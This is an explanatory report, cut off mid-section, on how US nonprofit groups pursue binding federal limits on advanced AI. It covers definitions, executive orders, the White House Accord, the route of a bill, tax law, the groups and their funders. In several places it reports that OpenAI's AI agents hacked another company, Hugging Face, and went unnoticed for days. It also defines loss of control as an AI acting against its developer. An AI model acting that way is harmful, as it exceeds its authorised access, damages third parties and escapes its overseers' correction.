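# How advocacy groups press for binding federal limits on advanced AI in the United States

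## What a binding federal limit is, and what it takes to get one

Since 2023, several American nonprofit groups have sought federal laws in response to warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some want outside audits of the companies that build it, some want the government to be able to order a company to shut down a dangerous system, and some want a permanent ban on building AI that outthinks people. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these measures. Several bills and drafts were circulating in Congress, a few of them bipartisan, but the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

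### What the words mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Because those systems keep changing, a statute has to define them by something measurable, usually the computing power used to train a model, the cost of that training, or the developer's revenue. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in July 2026. Its audit duties depend on a company's revenue and resources, according to *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, a survey of the pending bills by the Florida public radio station WLRN.

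Superintelligence is AI that surpasses human cognitive ability across most fields. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to ban it. Their summary covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", plus any system capable enough to dominate humans. A ban that used the word "match" would also cover systems that equal human ability without surpassing it.

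The phrase gained a second, official meaning on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, under which federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, compares the two meanings. For now the new term covers everything in the old statutory definition, including simple recommendation engines. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), pointed out that only Congress can change the definition in statute, though the order gave a White House adviser until late November to propose one. Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence now has to spell out what the word covers.

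Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its developer's instructions and the developer cannot reliably stop or correct it. Legislators saw a limited example in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI (systems that carry out tasks without constant human supervision) hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. People disagree about whether a large-scale loss of control is a real prospect. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that AI companies' pursuit of superintelligence was comparable to Russian roulette. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

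### Promises and duties

A binding limit is a legal duty or prohibition that the government can enforce with penalties or orders, whereas a company can take back a voluntary commitment. The two can be worded almost identically, so it helps to check what happens when someone ignores the measure.

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The signatories committed to monitoring what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, during training and after release, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. Each company is to have an internal team that checks the monitoring, and is also to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. A committee of each company's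 board is to read the reports and see that problems get fixed.

On paper, that is a good part of what the audit advocates ask for. But the Accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted, so each company chooses its own auditor and the auditor chooses the tests. The agreement is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, which also listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

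The Accord may still be enforceable indirectly. Arnold & Porter warned signatories that a company that breaks a public commitment may face an action for unfair or deceptive practices or, if it is publicly traded, an action by the Securities and Exchange Commission for misleading investors. Customers may also write the Accord's terms into contracts, and courts may come to treat them as the ordinary standard of care. But the first two actions punish a company for misleading people, so a company that openly announces it is dropping the audits has a decent defence.

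*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that the companies followed up in early December by committing to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026. It also reports that the White House expected an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, also sets no binding limit, though its procedures are much more elaborate. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework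 through which a company can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". That release is separate from release to the public. Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

So a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule. But according to the law firm Ropes & Gray in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the order, though voluntary, builds lasting institutions and marks the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. A later Congress that wanted compulsory testing could build on those institutions.

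The framework is hard to judge because the administration did not publish it. Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House in early August, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the rules would stay confidential. On 9 September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked the president to release them. A statute would mostly avoid this problem because Congress publishes the text.

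A president can also revoke an executive order, his own or a predecessor's, without anyone's approval, so any group that wants a limit to outlast one presidency needs a statute. In its summary of the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House credited Trump with eliminating the Biden administration's AI policies as soon as he returned to office.

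The administration defends stopping at voluntary measures by arguing that American companies lead the world because the government does not burden them, and that the officials and engineers who face new risks should work them out together. Companies can also rewrite a shared standard in weeks when models change, while a statute written around this year's models may fit next year's badly. Supporters of binding rules answer that the companies cannot be their own judges. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as the models get more powerful. The crux is whether companies would keep their promises under competitive pressure, for example when a failed audit would delay a release while a rival ships. The Accord may be enough if they would, but otherwise something outside the company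 has to make them.

### The hard case: a company's own policy, with a statute behind it

Leading AI companies publish safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared several in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that the policies commit companies to test their models at stated times and set out conditions under which companies will halt development or deployment if their safeguards fall short. Companies may update these policies over time, and the policies are voluntary unless a law makes them binding.

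California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

That duty is binding by the definition above, since a government can enforce it with penalties, but the company sets the limits itself. The statute lists topics that the framework must cover, such as how the company assesses catastrophic risk and whether it uses outside evaluators, and lets the company decide how strict to be on each. The company may loosen the framework later, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This creates a strange incentive to promise little, because a company that makes stricter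 commitments takes on more legal risk.

A law that holds AI companies to their own safety promises has some advantages. Developers usually know more about their models than legislators do, and a company can no longer drop a safeguard quietly. But such a law only enforces what the companies promised, so a group that wants a limit no company may cross still has to get that limit into the statute. Advocates can check any bill for who sets the limit and who can relax it.

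Like California, other states including New York have passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted. Any federal bill therefore raises the question of whether it should displace state law, which is called preemption. A federal floor lets states add stricter rules, while a federal ceiling forbids them to. In December 2026, legislators had not agreed on whether federal limits should displace state ones at all.

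### The route of a federal bill

A bill begins when a member of the House or Senate introduces it. Until then, it has no number and no committee can take it up. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which concerns shutting down advanced AI systems. By contrast, when Sanders and Casar announced their ban on 3 September, they published a summary and said they planned to introduce a bill.

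After introduction, the bill goes to one or more committees with authority over its subject. Most bills fail there, and no vote is needed to stop them. The chair decides whether to hold a hearing and whether to hold a markup, the session at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. If the chair holds neither, the bill usually fails.

In the House, majority-party leaders control which bills reach the floor, and a simple majority passes them. Leaders can also bring up less controversial bills under a faster procedure that requires a two-thirds vote. Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where members can keep debating it indefinitely unless three-fifths of all senators (60 when no seat is vacant) vote to close debate. The final vote needs only a simple majority, but 41 senators can prevent it from taking place. A special budget procedure avoids the 60-vote threshold,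 but it is a poor fit for a safety rule because it excludes provisions that have no more than an incidental effect on the budget.

The Senate passes many bills by unanimous consent instead, without a roll call. The leadership asks whether anyone objects, and one senator's objection is enough to block the bill from passing this way. The method works only for bills that no senator strongly opposes, which is unlikely to be true of a binding limit on some of the richest companies in the world.

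Both chambers must pass identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If he does neither, the bill becomes law unless Congress's adjournment prevented him from returning it, in which case it dies. On 14 September the president dismissed the AI executives' own calls for a slowdown, so a sponsor has to consider his decision on the bill from the beginning.

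Advocates can avoid several of these obstacles by putting the provision in a bill that Congress feels it has to pass, usually the annual defence authorisation or a bill that funds the government. Senators who would never give an AI bill its own floor time may accept two pages of it in a thousand-page bill. But a few leaders and committee chairs settle the contents of these bills, often late and in private, and opponents can use the same bill to pass provisions of their own.

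A bill also expires if it has not passed by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced an AI accountability bill in 2023 that expired this way, and WLRN reported in September 2026 that they were working with Ted Cruz on a revised version. A sponsor can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but the bill gets a new number and has to go through committee again. The House had one week of work in mid-September 2026 before it left until after the midterm elections. That gave the summer's bills little time beyond the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the seating of the new Congress.

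After the president signs a bill, the government still has to implement it. The Frontier Act, for instance, would create an under secretary of commerce with authority to license the organisations that assess AI companies. Somebody would have to fill that post and write the rules, and Congress would have to fund the work.

### Charities, lobbying groups and super PACs

Groups that want such a bill have to work within tax and election law, and what a group may do depends on the legal form it picks.

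A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the Internal Revenue Code, is a charity. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and foundations can fund it easily. In return, it may not support or oppose any candidate for office, and it may lobby only within limits. By default, lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of its activities, a vague standard that deters cautious lawyers. Most charities can choose instead to follow a formula, which allows them to spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of yearly spending on the charity's purposes and a share of further spending that falls in steps to 5%, up to a total of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year may use $250,000 of it to lobby, and one that spends $17 million or more may use $1 million. It may spend only a quarter of its allowance on urging the public to contact legislators.

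Lobbying in this sense means trying to influence legislation. Research that presents the facts fully and fairly usually doesn't count, even when it reaches a conclusion about a bill. Nor would a letter like ARI's, in which the signatories asked a president to publish a document. A charity can therefore do a lot for a cause without spending any of its lobbying allowance.

A 501(c)(4) is a social welfare organisation that may lobby without limit for its purposes. It may also do some electoral work, such as running advertisements for or against a candidate, as long as this is not its primary activity. Donors get no tax deduction, and the public generally does not learn who they are.

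A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, and it has to report its donors to the Federal Election Commission.

Advocacy groups run all three kinds of organisation because each can do something the others cannot, and money given to one cannot be freely used by another. The charity takes deductible gifts and foundation grants and pays for research and public education. The social welfare group pays for lobbyists when the charity's lobbying allowance runs short, and the super PAC makes legislators think about the next election. Related organisations can share offices and even staff if they keep separate accounts and each pays its share of the costs, but the charity may never subsidise the campaign work.

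### What disclosure shows

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, an organisation with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, a threshold that officials adjust for inflation. It then files quarterly reports that list its lobbyists, the issues and often the bill numbers they worked on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and its total lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Anyone can read the reports online.

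Lobbying reports leave out most of what an observer would like to know. A filer need not name the legislators or aides its lobbyists met, say which side it took, or attach the text it gave them. The spending total covers all of the filer's issues, so it doesn't show what a group spent on one bill. Employees who spend less than a fifth of their time on lobbying do not count as lobbyists, and spending on advertising and rallies might not appear. Some nonprofits may report under the broader tax-law definition of lobbying and others do not, so two groups' totals may measure different things. A bill's number in a report is good evidence that the group lobbied on it, but not that the lobbying influenced anyone.

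The money behind the groups is even harder to trace. Nonprofits file public tax returns, but they can file the return for 2026 as late as November 2027, and the public copy normally omits donors' names. Super PACs name their donors, but when a donor is a 501(c)(4), their filings often don't show who funded it.

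## The groups, their leaders and their money

Two public texts in 2023 set off the advocacy that followed. In March the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to force a pause if the laboratories would not stop on their own. The laboratories carried on. In May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement, quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI all signed it, which was easy to do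 because it made no specific demands of them.

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), argued in May 2025 that Congress had been open to acting in the spring of 2023, but that the AI safety movement wasted the chance because it had neither a concrete policy to offer nor a network in the capital to support one. He was raising money for such a network at the time, so he had a reason to overstate how good the chance had been. The dates do support his claim that the movement had no concrete policy ready. CAIP did not publish its own model bill until April 2024, and a year later Green-Lowe still knew of no comparable text from anyone else.

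CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) late that year. The AI Policy Network (AIPN) began lobbying Congress in early 2024.

Three of the groups have names that are easy to mix up. The AI Policy Institute, which Daniel Colson started in 2023, is known for its opinion polls about AI. The AI Policy Network (AIPN) lobbies. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) also lobbied, but it was a separate organisation, and AIPN was still looking for donors after CAIP had closed. It is unclear how closely the Institute and AIPN are connected, so a poll from one and a briefing from the other may not be independent.

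### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

CAIP's finances are unusually well known because Green-Lowe published them in an attempt to save it. In May 2025 he wrote that CAIP needed $1.6 million a year to keep its team of ten and had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month. More than 90% of the money went on staff. Two were lobbyists, who covered 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. The others wrote policy, organised volunteers, dealt with the press or raised funds. Green-Lowe thought a smaller team would not work. When CAIP had tried going without some of these roles, congressional offices asked which part of the public it represented or whom it had consulted, and it had no persuasive answer.

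A year earlier, several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe's main difficulty was finding people to hire. In 2025 funding for the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and five other funders did not fund it. According to Green-Lowe, none of them offered a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects or no longer believed that politics was an effective way to make AI safe, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor investment. CAIP's *AI Policy Weekly #77* announced that the group was winding down. In its last normal week, a staff member finished estimating what the model bill would cost the government and industry.

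A former employee's essay, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (AIS stands for AI safety), puts more of the blame on CAIP. It says CAIP hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreements about direction also contributed to two founding members leaving early. Several people who knew the funders told the former employee that these failings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy.

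The essay also argues that funders set the bar for advocacy too high because of two fears. The first is that a weak group will use up time that congressional staff would otherwise have given to a better one. The essay replies that groups compete for that time more with other causes than with their allies, and that a staffer who becomes interested in AI risk will probably take more meetings on it. The second fear is that clumsy advocates could make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. The essay finds this more persuasive, but argues that AI was going to become political whatever advocates did. Habit may also matter, since by the essay's count the main funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy specialists, and AI governance has at least three researchers for every advocate.

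Both accounts come from people who lost their jobs in the closure. The essay is more believable because its author first thought funders opposed advocacy in general, then partly abandoned that view after talking to people who knew the funders.

Publicity may also have frightened donors. A government relations specialist who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal said that press coverage linking AI safety groups to their funders, including Politico's, had made federal policy work riskier for any prominent donor. The specialist did not know whether this had affected CAIP. If it did, attacks on Open Philanthropy's influence contributed to CAIP's closure, even though Open Philanthropy had declined to fund CAIP.

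### The main groups in 2026

The field kept growing after CAIP closed. The Alliance for Secure AI started in June 2025, and ControlAI, a British group, began briefing Congress at about the same time. In March 2026 conservative groups and campaigners for children's online safety launched a similarly named coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future. According to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026), the White House had just released a light-touch AI framework that was unlikely to satisfy its members. By December the left also had a new group, Irreplaceable.

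The table lists ten groups that work on federal limits. Some budgets are missing because nonprofit money is generally hard to trace.

| Group | Began | Leading figures | Form, size and known money | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 2023; US work from mid-2025 | Andrea Miotti; Connor Leahy (US) | Nonprofit; fewer than 15 staff up to January 2026 | A worldwide ban on superintelligence |
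| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Late 2023 | Brad Carson, Eric Gastfriend | 501(c)(4) with a sister charity; Coefficient Giving, Omidyar Network and others | Rules that protect the public and still allow innovation |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Max Tegmark | Charity with its own 501(c)(4); Vitalik Buterin | Steering powerful technology away from large-scale harm |
| AI Policy Network | Lobbying since early 2024 | Mark Beall (lobbying) | 501(c)(4); seeking donors in 2025 | Bringing the risks of superintelligence into national security debate |
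| Alliance for Secure AI | June 2025 | Brendan Steinhauser | Nonprofit | Educating the public, policymakers and journalists about advanced AI |
| Encode AI | 2020 | Sneha Revanur | 501(c)(4); FLI, Survival and Flourishing Fund | Safeguards against present and future harms from AI |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | By 2024 | Dan Hendrycks (guidance) | 501(c)(4) arm of CAIS; Survival and Flourishing Fund | AI safety as national security, especially control of chips |
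| PauseAI US | An offshoot of PauseAI (2023) | Holly Elmore | Nonprofit; more than 15 local groups in 2025 | A treaty against building human-level AI or superintelligence until it is safe |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000 | Nate Soares, Malo Bourgon, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Charity | Preventing the creation of superintelligence |
| Irreplaceable | 2026 | Phil Aroneanu | Takes donations through ActBlue; seven-figure campaign | A halt to frontier AI development |

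ARI is the broadest of these groups and, by the former CAIP employee's 2025 estimate, had the largest team. It works on both the harms AI already causes and catastrophic risk, and employs policy researchers as well as experienced Washington operatives. That breadth makes it easier for ARI to find something it agrees on with a congressional office. ARI endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act on the day it was introduced, as Chris MacKenzie announced in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*.

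AIPN and the CAIS Action Fund present AI safety mainly as a national security problem. Beall, who leads AIPN's lobbying, came from the Defense Department and has warned about superintelligence on Fox News and before the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The Action Fund works on chip security, including ways to verify where exported chips are, and on giving the office that enforces export controls more capacity. These measures are attractive because a legislator can support them without accepting that AI might kill everyone. But a legislator who has heard only the chip argument may not be much help in a debate about shutting down a model.

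Encode, which Revanur founded as a student organisation, works at more levels than most groups. It has co-sponsored state bills and worked on the annual defence bill. Encode says its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was central to California's frontier AI law and had worked at the CAIS Action Fund. In July 2026, Encode gave organisational support to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to control the speed of AI research.

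ControlAI, PauseAI US and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) talk openly about extinction. ControlAI requests meetings with as many legislators as it can, explains the danger in plain terms and asks each of them to take a public position. ControlAI (2026) described its British campaign as a proof of concept that it was repeating in the United States, Canada and Germany. In the US it calls itself strictly non-partisan, and it declines to support measures that don't address the extinction risk, such as a moratorium on data centres. That keeps its message simple but loses it some possible allies, since plenty of people dislike data centres for reasons unrelated to extinction.

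MIRI is much older than the others and spent most of its history on technical research. Yudkowsky, its founder, and Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the book led Representative Casar, who later proposed the ban on superintelligence with Senator Sanders, to take the danger seriously. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. He told New York magazine that in the autumn of 2026 about six representatives came by during a meeting he had planned with just one, asking how much time was left and what they should do. Only Soares is quoted on this meeting, but his account fits the general rise in congressional interest after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

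Steinhauser and Aroneanu came from opposite ends of American politics. Steinhauser is a Republican strategist from Texas. International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative* quotes his complaint that companies sell AI as a miracle cure while few people ask what society might give up. Aroneanu helped found the climate campaign 350.org. In early December 2026 he told the Associated Press that a halt would give Congress, which moves slowly, time to write good law. Irreplaceable's home page also raises jobs, children's safety and electricity bills.

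### Where the money comes from

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, are the donors critics name most often. Most of their money goes where Coefficient Giving recommends. That organisation was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, when it changed its name as it tried to attract other donors. By then the two had given away more than $4 billion, including more than $600 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The largest share went to global health, such as malaria prevention. They came to AI through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to help others.

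Their clearest tie among the Washington groups is to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3 million over two years to ARI, and another on the same terms to its sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation. If the two grants ran at the same time, they came to $3 million a year, nearly twice what CAIP needed for its whole staff. ARI also lists Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and several individuals as donors. Its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* adds that the group takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States, and that donors have no part in running it.

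The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn backs, has supported CAIP, Encode, the CAIS Action Fund and, according to a comment on the former employee's essay, PauseAI. FLI gets most of its money from a 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The gift, also in cryptocurrency, was worth more than $600 million at the time, so FLI can fund other groups as well as its own work. It gave Encode a fairly large grant.

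These sums are small compared with what donors spend on AI safety research. The essay's best guess for 2025 was that about 2.5% of AI safety funding, or some $20 million a year, went to direct advocacy. It called this estimate very rough, partly because funders do not publish every grant, and gave a 90% confidence range of 1% to 15%.

In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that favours AI safeguards and supports a network of super PACs. That is about as much as the essay's estimate for a year of direct advocacy by the entire field. Anthropic specified that its money must not be used to influence federal elections. Public First Action passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, but Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* concludes that this money must have come from other donors, whom the group would not name. Anthropic's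 gift can still help campaigns indirectly, because it can pay for the group's other work and free other donors' money for elections.

Several of the individual donors also have a financial interest in AI companies. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and in November 2025 Forbes put his and Tuna's stake at an estimated $500 million. Earlier that year they had moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle, so their philanthropy can still profit from it but they personally cannot. Tuna said the move was meant to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

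People draw opposite conclusions from these stakes. Critics in industry and on the right suspect that donors close to Anthropic want rules that would burden its competitors. Some people inside the AI safety movement suspect that the same donors avoid funding anyone who might really slow the companies down. A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal made that argument but gave Tallinn as a counterexample, since he owned part of Anthropic and still funded CAIP. The former employee, replying to a similar comment on the essay, thought profit an unlikely motive and suggested that some major funders consider lobbying for rules premature because they trust AI companies to behave responsibly. Trust and self-interest would produce much the same pattern of grants, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which motive is behind them.

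### The charge of "one checkbook"

Jordan Schachtel, who publishes the newsletter The Dossier, argued in the conservative magazine American Greatness in July 2026 that the coalition for AI limits is "one checkbook". In his view, the groups are fronts for a single set of donors, and the conservative ones exist to make a left-wing project acceptable to Republicans.

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then advising Trump on AI, had made a similar argument in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported his claim that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had changed the American debate. He cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States saw more benefit than harm in AI. The article also included the reply that leaders across the political spectrum share the concern about risk and that the funding supports nonpartisan work. The poll is weak evidence for Sacks's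 claim. Americans and Chinese differ in their politics, their media and their recent experience of technology companies, so the poll alone cannot show how much of the gap any grant caused.

Schachtel's strongest example is Humans First. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* reported that two CAIS employees, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, had incorporated the group, and that CAIS had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Humans First presented itself as a nonpartisan movement of everyday people and brought in Joe Allen, an associate of Steve Bannon, as a co-founder. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) also found that the group grew out of a CAIS project and that its early funding came from Open Philanthropy.

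Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who took over Humans First in the spring of 2026, answered that the group had separated from CAIS before she joined and that Moskovitz had not given CAIS money for several years. "We have not taken any money from him," she told the Examiner. Her answer addresses the group's current funding but does not dispute Schachtel's account of its origin. Schachtel conceded that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may hold their views on AI sincerely, which makes it harder to call the conservative support fake. He also claimed that the real aim is censorship, but he based this on his reading of what effective altruists mean by "safety" and cited no Humans First proposal to regulate speech.

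The charge does much less well against the rest of the field:

- ARI fits it in part. Coefficient Giving is a major donor, but ARI says so openly and has others.
- The CAIS Action Fund has a parent that took a lot of Coefficient Giving's money, while the fund itself has had grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
- FLI received $1 million from Tuna and Moskovitz about a decade before the Forbes article, which is trivial beside Buterin's gift.
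- Encode's known money comes from FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
- MIRI took large research grants from Open Philanthropy up to 2020, before it turned to public campaigning.
- CAIP asked Open Philanthropy for help and closed without it.

Too little is publicly known about who funds ControlAI, AIPN, the Alliance for Secure AI, PauseAI US and Irreplaceable to confirm or dismiss the charge. Critics can suggest that a group's money comes from Moskovitz, and the group can settle the matter only by publishing a list of its donors.

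CAIP's failure is the hardest fact to reconcile with Schachtel's claim that one donor runs the coalition. It would be strange for such a donor to let the coalition's most explicit champion of strong federal legislation fail for lack of $1.6 million. Perhaps he thought the group was badly run, but in that case he was judging grants one at a time, as foundations do, rather than directing a coalition. The coalition also has at least five sources of money: Tuna and Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin, Omidyar Network and, through Public First Action, Anthropic.

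A stronger criticism is that a few rich donors from one social world pay for much of the advocacy. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* makes a version of this argument, tracing careers and donations between AI safety groups and noting that Tallinn is behind both of Encode's known funders. He helped found FLI, but the Review is wrong that he leads it, since Tegmark is its president. The article also claims there was a premeditated effort to exploit the Hugging Face hack. Its evidence is mostly that the people involved know each other, which would be expected in a small field even if they had planned nothing.

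The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, counted $5.9 billion in spending by the effective altruism movement over six years. That total includes left-of-centre political causes and nonprofit grantmaking as well as lobbying. Spending on direct AI safety advocacy is much smaller, at roughly $20 million a year, so the total is of very little use for identifying who is lobbying Congress on AI.

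If six groups endorse a bill and four of them depend on the same two donors, a legislator has heard from fewer than six independent voices, though the shared funding doesn't make the groups' arguments wrong. The same applies on the other side of the debate, where industry money supports groups such as Build American AI, another 501(c)(4) that doesn't disclose its donors.

### What each kind of money costs

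Foundations give large amounts, but on their own schedules. In May 2025, with weeks of cash left, CAIP was hoping for a decision from FLI in June and a payment from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in September or October. A private donor had promised to support a charity that CAIP was setting up, but the Internal Revenue Service had not yet approved the charity. Any one of these sources might have let CAIP keep some staff, but none could arrive in time. A group that has to lay off its lobbyists also loses their relationships with congressional offices.

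Tax law also prevents many foundations, donor-advised funds (accounts that people use to give to charity) and company matching schemes from giving to a 501(c)(4). The former CAIP employee estimates in the essay that this rules out about 38% of American giving. As a result, 501(c)(4)s, which are the organisations freest to lobby, depend more on the few large donors willing to fund them.

Small donations are the best defence against the charge that a group's money all comes from one source. A group with thousands of donors can survive the loss of any one of them, and it can tell a congressional office whom it represents. But finding donors takes staff and time that a new group seldom has. CAIP had no fundraiser until October 2024, and then had about seven months to build a donor base before its cash ran down.

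Money from people who work at AI companies may soon exceed all other funding. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht predicted in July 2026 that employees of the leading companies would become very rich as those companies went public, and that many would want to spend on AI policy. He worried that only a handful of groups could take the money, and that most of them shared one set of tactics. The new donors would then either give too much to those few, inviting a backlash, or keep their money. Leicht had his own reasons for wanting more variety, since he had just disagreed with ARI over a draft federal bill that he liked and ARI opposed, but his point about capacity holds regardless of who was right about the draft.

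This money comes quickly, and its donors understand the technology. It also lets opponents ask whether a group's bill suits the donors' employer. ARI's rule against corporate money is meant to avoid that question, but Leicht describes ARI as connected to Public First, the network to which Anthropic gave its $20 million. Opponents will not care much that the money went into a different account. Anonymous donations are also awkward for groups that make transparency from AI companies one of their main demands. When Transformer asked Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 to Public First's super PAC, about the undisclosed money, he said that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is standard in American politics, but that does little to justify the inconsistency.

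A group's fundraising and partners can also make it harder to win support from one of the parties. Irreplaceable raises donations through ActBlue, the platform that Democratic candidates use, and its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* names partners such as the Sunrise Movement, Women's March and National Nurses United. These partners quickly give it volunteers and experienced organisers, but such ties also give Republican offices an easy reason to decline a meeting.

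In March 2026 Humans First brought Trump supporters and progressive organisers together in a New York church hall, but a month later it relaunched as a conservative group under Kremer. She told the Examiner that the joint version was never going to succeed because left and right work so differently, down to their vocabulary. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists signed the group's letter asking him to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release.

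A grantmaker who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog wrote that millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre groups working on catastrophic AI risk, but that years of searching had turned up only a few worth funding. A conservative group that accepts such money can hire staff at once, but it also gives Schachtel material for another article. If it refuses, it has to raise the money itself, as Kremer said she was doing in May.

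## Choosing which limit to demand

Once a group has money and staff, it has to decide what to ask Congress for. The options range from a power the government would use only in an emergency to a treaty that would stop most large-scale AI training worldwide. Some would bind a company only after something has gone wrong, and others would bind it before it has trained anything.

The narrowest demand is for an emergency shutdown power, the legal authority to make a company slow, suspend or turn off an AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical means to do this but otherwise leave them free to build what they like, which makes it fairly easy to support. On 8 October 2026 Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, shared a stage with Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government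 technology, both men rejected slowing AI down and backed a kill switch. Such a power helps only if someone notices the emergency in time. OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had hacked Hugging Face. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives the delay as nearly two weeks.

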